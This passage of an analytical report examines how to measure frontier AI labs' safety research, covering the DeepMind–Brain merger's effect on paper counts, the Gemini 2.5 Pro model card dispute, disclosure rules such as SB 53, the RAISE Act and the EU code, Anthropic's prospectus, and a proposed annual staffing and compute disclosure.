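A merger can raise a lab's count of safety research even if nobody changes what they work on. Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind without Google Brain up to April 2023 and the combined lab after that. Almost 16 of their 31 months of data come from before the merger, so the lab they counted grew halfway through. This has little effect on their main result, a breakdown of topics over the whole period, but it would distort a yearly trend. Strauss and colleagues avoided the problem by combining Google and DeepMind throughout.

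Suppose that, under a broad definition of safety, DeepMind publishes 10 safety papers a year, Brain publishes 5 and the Responsible AI teams publish 6. Suppose also that every researcher keeps working at the same pace, and that the team that leaves in 2026 accounts for 4 papers a year.

| Period | Papers from the lab alone | Papers from all of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 10 | 21 |
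| After Brain joins | 15 | 21 |
| After the Responsible AI teams join | 21 | 21 |
| After the responsibility team leaves | 17 | 21 |

Someone who counted only the lab's papers would find that safety research more than doubled and then fell by a fifth, although no research had started or stopped. The count for all of Google correctly stays flat, but it can hide a change inside the lab. If Google DeepMind published 5 fewer safety papers and Google Research published 5 more, the total would still be 21.

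Safety's share of staff has a similar problem. If 100 of a lab's 2,000 employees work on safety and a product team of 500 joins, the share immediately falls from 5% to 4%. The move could eventually affect safety work, but that fall is not evidence of whether it will.

The financial record has a break as well. Alba and Love report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved DeepMind's costs out of "Other Bets", its category for ventures outside the main Google business. Anyone using that category to track DeepMind's spending would see a drop caused by the accounting change.

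Adding Brain should have raised Google DeepMind's paper count. The change in what counts as Google DeepMind is therefore unlikely to explain a fall after the merger, though it is much more likely to explain a rise.

### Comparing Google DeepMind with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute's list of narrow safety papers allows a simple difference-in-differences comparison of Google DeepMind with Anthropic and OpenAI. Between 2023 and 2025, Google DeepMind's papers fell from 13 to 9, while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20 and OpenAI's from 2 to 9.

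How Google DeepMind compares with OpenAI depends on the starting year. OpenAI's output fell from 12 papers in 2024 to 9 in 2025, and Google DeepMind's fell from 11 to 9.

| Period | Comparison lab | Google DeepMind's change | Comparison lab's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic | −4 | +13 | −17 |
| 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI | −4 | +7 | −11 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Anthropic | −2 | +9 | −11 |
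| 2024 to 2025 | OpenAI | −2 | −3 | +1 |

If the comparison starts in 2024, Google DeepMind's output no longer declines relative to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's output fell by two papers in each year, so the difference comes entirely from OpenAI's increase from 2 papers to 12 in 2024. The shorter comparison isn't a better estimate of the merger's effect, because both of its years are after the merger, but it shows how much the longer comparison depends on one unusually low year at OpenAI.

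Even this reversal depends on OpenAI's count for 2024, which the Institute's 2025 summer edition listed as 7 papers, not 12. With the lower figure, OpenAI's output would have risen by 2 papers in 2025, and Google DeepMind would again show a relative decline of 4 papers.

Most of the 17-paper gap with Anthropic also comes from the other lab, whose count grew by 13 while Google DeepMind's fell by only 4. With counts this small, a drop from 13 to 9 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of 17, but the most likely one is that Anthropic was a young company hiring quickly. We can't assume that Google DeepMind would have grown at the same rate without the merger.

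The 2023 count is also an unreliable baseline for Google DeepMind before the merger. The merger came 109 days into the year, so if the lab published its 13 papers at a steady pace, only about 4 came out beforehand. Many of the others would have been under way by then, so work on most of the 13 probably began before the merger. A proper baseline would need counts for at least 2020 to 2022, which the list doesn't include.

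Anthropic and OpenAI were also selling products in these years. If product pressure reduced safety output at all three labs by 3 papers a year, subtracting one lab's change from another's would cancel the reduction, and the estimated effect would be zero. At best, this comparison could detect an effect of the merger beyond what was happening at other commercial labs.

Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing, reported in April 2025, could have lowered its paper count for that year even if its research hadn't changed. Its output then recovered. At the pace of the first five months of 2026, the lab would publish about 17 papers that year, 4 more than in 2023, and its decline relative to Anthropic since 2023 would shrink from 17 papers to about 8. A lasting effect of the merger wouldn't normally fade while the lab was taking on more product work, but five months of papers are too few to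 rule one out.

### Staff and safety rules

The staffing evidence points to growth. The AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, while the lab was building and releasing Gemini. Nearly all of that increase would have to be transfers from Brain for the long-term safety effort not to have grown, and the new organization was also recruiting from outside.

The lab also continued to publish plans for preventing extreme harm. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) says that AGI could arrive within the coming years and sets out the lab's approach to making it safe. The technical paper behind this post is 145 pages long but would add only one to a count of papers.

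In May 2024, Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and responds to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the updated version also covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The Institute's reviewers gave the lab a C for its framework. They found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. This is an important weakness in a lab under pressure to ship, because the executives who want a launch may also decide whether it is safe.

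The framework is weak evidence about the merger's effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI adopted similar ones without a merger. All three companies were responding to more capable models and to demands from governments.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest sign of product pressure at the merged lab is the dispute over Google's documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, then its most capable, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and within days made it free to everyone in the Gemini app. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release, but critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google added more detail later in April.

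Critics argued that the delay broke promises Google had made to governments. In 2023, Google had agreed with the White House to publish reports on major new models, and in 2024 it had signed commitments made at a summit in Seoul that call for companies to be open about how they manage severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British members of Parliament and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

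Google first defended itself by calling the model an "experimental" release. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. After the open letter, it said it was honoring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

Google is right to distinguish testing from documentation. A company can finish its tests before a launch and write them up afterward, so a late model card doesn't prove that it skipped any. But the "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay. A widely available model poses the same risks whatever its maker calls it, and outsiders need the test results while they can still influence the release.

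Google (2026) says it evaluates a wide range of risks before each launch and publishes model cards and other reports. Outsiders could more easily check a promise to publish the model card on launch day than a promise to evaluate the risks.

The dispute is better evidence about openness than about the amount of safety research. The Institute's paper list excludes model cards, so publishing this one on time would not have changed the 2025 count. The merger also may not have caused the delay. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Competition between labs explains both cases more simply than a reorganization at one of them.

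### What a better comparison would need

The merger is strong evidence against the claim that shifting a research lab toward products must shrink its long-term safety team, because Google DeepMind's team grew during that shift. The team might have grown faster without the merger, or it might have grown more slowly, since Gemini gave the company both a more powerful model to study and a stronger reason to study it. The available figures don't show which. They are even less useful for measuring safety research in the broad sense, because Google so often moved the teams responsible for much of it.

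A study could avoid the changing definition of the lab by following individual people. Researchers would list everyone at DeepMind, Google Brain and the Responsible AI teams who wrote a safety paper between 2020 and 2022, then record what each person published through 2026, including those who left Google. Moving a team between divisions wouldn't change the list. Preprints from before the merger usually name each author's group, so most of this information is public.

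The study could also compare former DeepMind researchers with former Brain researchers. Brain was already part of Google's main research division, while DeepMind had been more independent, so the merger probably changed working life more for DeepMind's researchers. If their safety output fell but former Brain researchers' output didn't, product pressure would be a more plausible cause than something that affected all of Google. The study would miss new hires, who may account for much of the safety team's growth, and it would still depend on what Google allowed its researchers to publish.

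## What do laws and share offerings make the labs disclose?

No law or code reviewed here requires a frontier lab to publish how many people or how much compute or money it devotes to safety research. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made its total staff and costs public. Those totals help in calculating safety's share, but the amounts devoted to safety are still missing. The missing figures wouldn't be hard to define, because governments have collected similar statistics on research for decades.

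### California, New York and the European Union

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. They must update it every year and report their risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A lab can meet all of these duties without giving figures. For example, it has to describe its internal governance, but it doesn't have to disclose how many people carry it out.

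The labs send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally, and the public has no right to see those summaries. Labs may also redact trade secrets from what they publish. But the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, so if a lab volunteered a staffing figure, it would carry more legal weight than a survey answer.

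New York's RAISE Act comes closest to requiring a regular company return. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for a privately held company, its owners. The act also has a section on rulemaking (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It is unclear whether the department could use that section to demand staffing figures, and a lab would probably contest the attempt.

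The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of the three that addresses resources directly. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The resources listed are staff, money, information and computing power.

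The code sets no number for "appropriate," so a lab with 30 people on this work and a lab with 300 could both claim to comply. The code's documentation form for each model does include a compute figure, but that figure is the total used for training.

| Rule | Figure for safety staff, compute or spending | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | Framework, reports on new models | Summaries of internal risk assessments |
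| RAISE Act | None | Safety framework | Disclosure statement, incident reports |
| EU code | None, though resources must be "appropriate" | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Full framework and model reports |

The European Commission has the clearest power to obtain more information. Under the AI Act, it can ask a developer for anything it needs to check compliance, and it could reasonably ask a signatory what resources the signatory judged appropriate. The Commission would have to keep trade secrets in the answer confidential, so researchers might learn nothing.

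### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so the totals it reports are more reliable than press estimates. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. On November 18, it priced the shares at $83 and sold about 956 million of its own, for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

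| Anthropic | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Personnel | – | $3.2 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026), the 2026 compute figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the personnel data from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). None of these figures separates safety from other work. The compute figure doesn't isolate research either, since Anthropic uses its infrastructure both to train Claude and to run it for customers.

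Total headcounts still help put the size of a safety team in context. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, five times as many as at the end of 2024. If the company had employed 100 safety researchers throughout those 21 months, their share of staff would have fallen from about 9% to 1.9%.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 2.8 times as much as personnel in the first half of 2026, so a head count alone would leave out the larger part of what research costs. Pay is also a poor measure, because if the value of new share grants doubled, spending on safety staff would jump even if nobody joined the team. 杨 reports that $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion Anthropic spent on personnel in the third quarter was compensation in shares.

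American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not to divide it by subject. Securities rules require it to disclose the number of employees, if that is material, and any staffing measures that managers focus on in running the business. A lab that manages its safety work by head count would have some reason to report its safety head count, though it could argue that it manages by results instead.

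Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of unexpected behavior by autonomous systems, security problems, fraud, and potential "existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Neither account is much evidence of how much effort Anthropic puts into safety, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and could give the same frank warning whether their safety budgets were large or small.

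Before the filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to look for safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and for signs that safeguards might slow releases. The list didn't include safety spending. Investors may not care much how much a lab spends on safety, since the share price depends on whether something goes wrong.

A shareholder proposal that Anthropic publish its safety staffing would fail if the seven cofounders opposed it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they control holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

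Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit. The report must include objective facts, measured against standards that the board chooses. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, so safety staff and compute would be natural measures, but the board is free to choose others.

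The same duty applies to OpenAI's public benefit corporation, but OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. The company submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 and hadn't decided when to list its shares (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It would have to make the document public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

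### Alphabet and DeepMind's accounts

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has published audited accounts for two decades, but they are less informative than Anthropic's because Alphabet is so much larger. It reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending for 2024, covering everything from search to self-driving cars. It groups the cost of developing its general AI models with other central costs in a category of shared corporate activities. If Google DeepMind had doubled its safety spending that year from, say, $100 million to $200 million, Alphabet's research and development total would have risen by 0.2%.

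DeepMind's British company files separate accounts, which give its revenue, costs and staff. They cover only that legal entity, not the whole lab, which has included Google Brain's American researchers since 2023. British law requires larger companies to report their average number of employees in each category of staff, and the directors choose the categories based on how the business is organized. DeepMind's directors could make safety research a category, but they don't have to.

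### How countries count research

Statisticians have long had to deal with mixed work. Their standard guide is the *Frascati Manual*, which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, last revised in 2015. Under its definition, research and development must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and must produce results that others could reproduce or use.

The manual measures staff in full-time equivalents:

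FTE = hours spent on research in the year ÷ hours a full-time employee normally works in the year

Someone who works only on research but joins partway through the year therefore counts as a fraction too. These rules provide answers to several of the disputes over safety staff and spending.

| Disputed case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who spends half the year on safety research | Count hours | 0.5 FTE |
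| Running an existing monitor on a model's work | Leave out routine operations | Not research |
| Inventing a better monitor | Include uncertain work that adds knowledge | Research |
| OpenAI's grants to outside alignment researchers | Separate research done in-house from research paid for elsewhere | Reported, but not as the lab's own work |
| Visiting fellow on a safety team | List outside staff separately from employees | Separate row |
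| RLHF for a new model | Apply the tests above, then ask its main purpose | Research if novel; purpose still disputed |

The manual's rule for drug trials is a good guide to work on products already in use. Trials before a drug's approval count as research, but later trials count only if they lead to a further scientific or technical advance. By analogy, reviewing misuse reports to block abusive accounts wouldn't count, but using the same reports to discover a new kind of attack would.

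The manual is little help in classifying RLHF. It has criteria for deciding whether a project is research and for sorting research by main purpose, but no test for whether improving a chatbot's answers is mainly a safety purpose. Any disclosure would need its own rule for that.

Labs may already be producing some of these numbers. The United States runs a mandatory survey that asks a sample of companies about research spending and staff, but the government publishes only totals that don't identify any company. Companies that claim research tax credits also have to work out which staff time and costs qualify. Neither process separates safety research from other research, but both require a lab to separate research from its other work, which is part of what measuring safety research requires.

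### A minimal annual disclosure

A useful disclosure could be a small table listing FTEs and compute for safety research and for all research. The simplest way to handle disputed projects is to give them their own row. "Safety only" would cover research that is meant to prevent large-scale harm and that the lab doesn't expect to make its products more useful. "Mixed" would cover safety research that also makes products more useful, including most RLHF. The figures below are invented, and one unit of compute is 1% of the lab's 2025 research compute.

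| | Staff (FTE), 2025 | Staff (FTE), 2026 | Compute, 2025 | Compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 100 | 120 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed | 150 | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Other research | 750 | 1,680 | 88 | 267 |
| All research | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 300 |

This lab's safety staff grew by 20% and their compute by 50%, but their share of research staff fell from 10% to 6%, or from 25% to 16% if all mixed work counts as safety. Their share of compute fell from 2% to 1%, or from 12% to 11% with mixed work included. People who disagree about whether RLHF is safety work could each use the figure they prefer, and here they would agree that safety's share fell.

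The lab would have to assign each project a category when it approves it, before anyone knows whether the results will help a product. Compute should be measured in a standard unit that adjusts for faster chips.

The table should also cover the years before the labs sold products. OpenAI would need to go back to at least 2018, and Google would need separate figures for DeepMind and Brain before their merger. The labs should be able to estimate these figures from old payroll and computing records, with wider margins of error for the early years.

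An outside auditor would then check that the totals match the lab's payroll and computing bills, and that a random sample of projects are in the right categories. If the auditor moved 10 of 50 sampled "safety only" projects to another row, and projects were similar in size, the lab's 120 "safety only" FTEs would be closer to 96. Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, so people who could do this sampling may soon be on site there.

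### What the labs might object to

The most likely objection to the proposed table is secrecy. The table would give rivals little help with recruiting, because it doesn't list teams or topics. The total for research compute is more sensitive, because it could reveal how much capacity a lab is putting into its next model. Labs could publish that row as an index, as in the example, and give regulators the actual amount. Growth rates and shares would still be correct. Delaying publication by a year would make the figures even less useful to rivals and barely affect anyone studying a trend.

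Labs could also inflate the numbers by relabelling, for example by calling a 60-person reliability team a safety team. The auditor should catch this if the definitions stay fixed. When a definition has to change, the lab would report one year under both versions, say 120 FTEs under the old and 180 under the new, so readers can see that the new definition added the extra 60.

A lab under pressure to raise its count could game it more subtly by hiring inexperienced people and giving them little to work with, which would be hard to stop. The compute rows would reveal part of this, since a team with 10% of the researchers and 1% of the compute probably isn't doing much work on large models. But some good safety research needs hardly any compute, so a low figure should be investigated before anyone draws conclusions from it.

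The strongest objection is that the first lab to disclose would be at a disadvantage. A lab that honestly reported 6% would look worse than a rival that published nothing, even if the rival's figure were 2%. This is a reason to require disclosure from all large developers at once. New York lawmakers could do so by adding the table to the disclosure statement that labs must already file and requiring the department to publish it.
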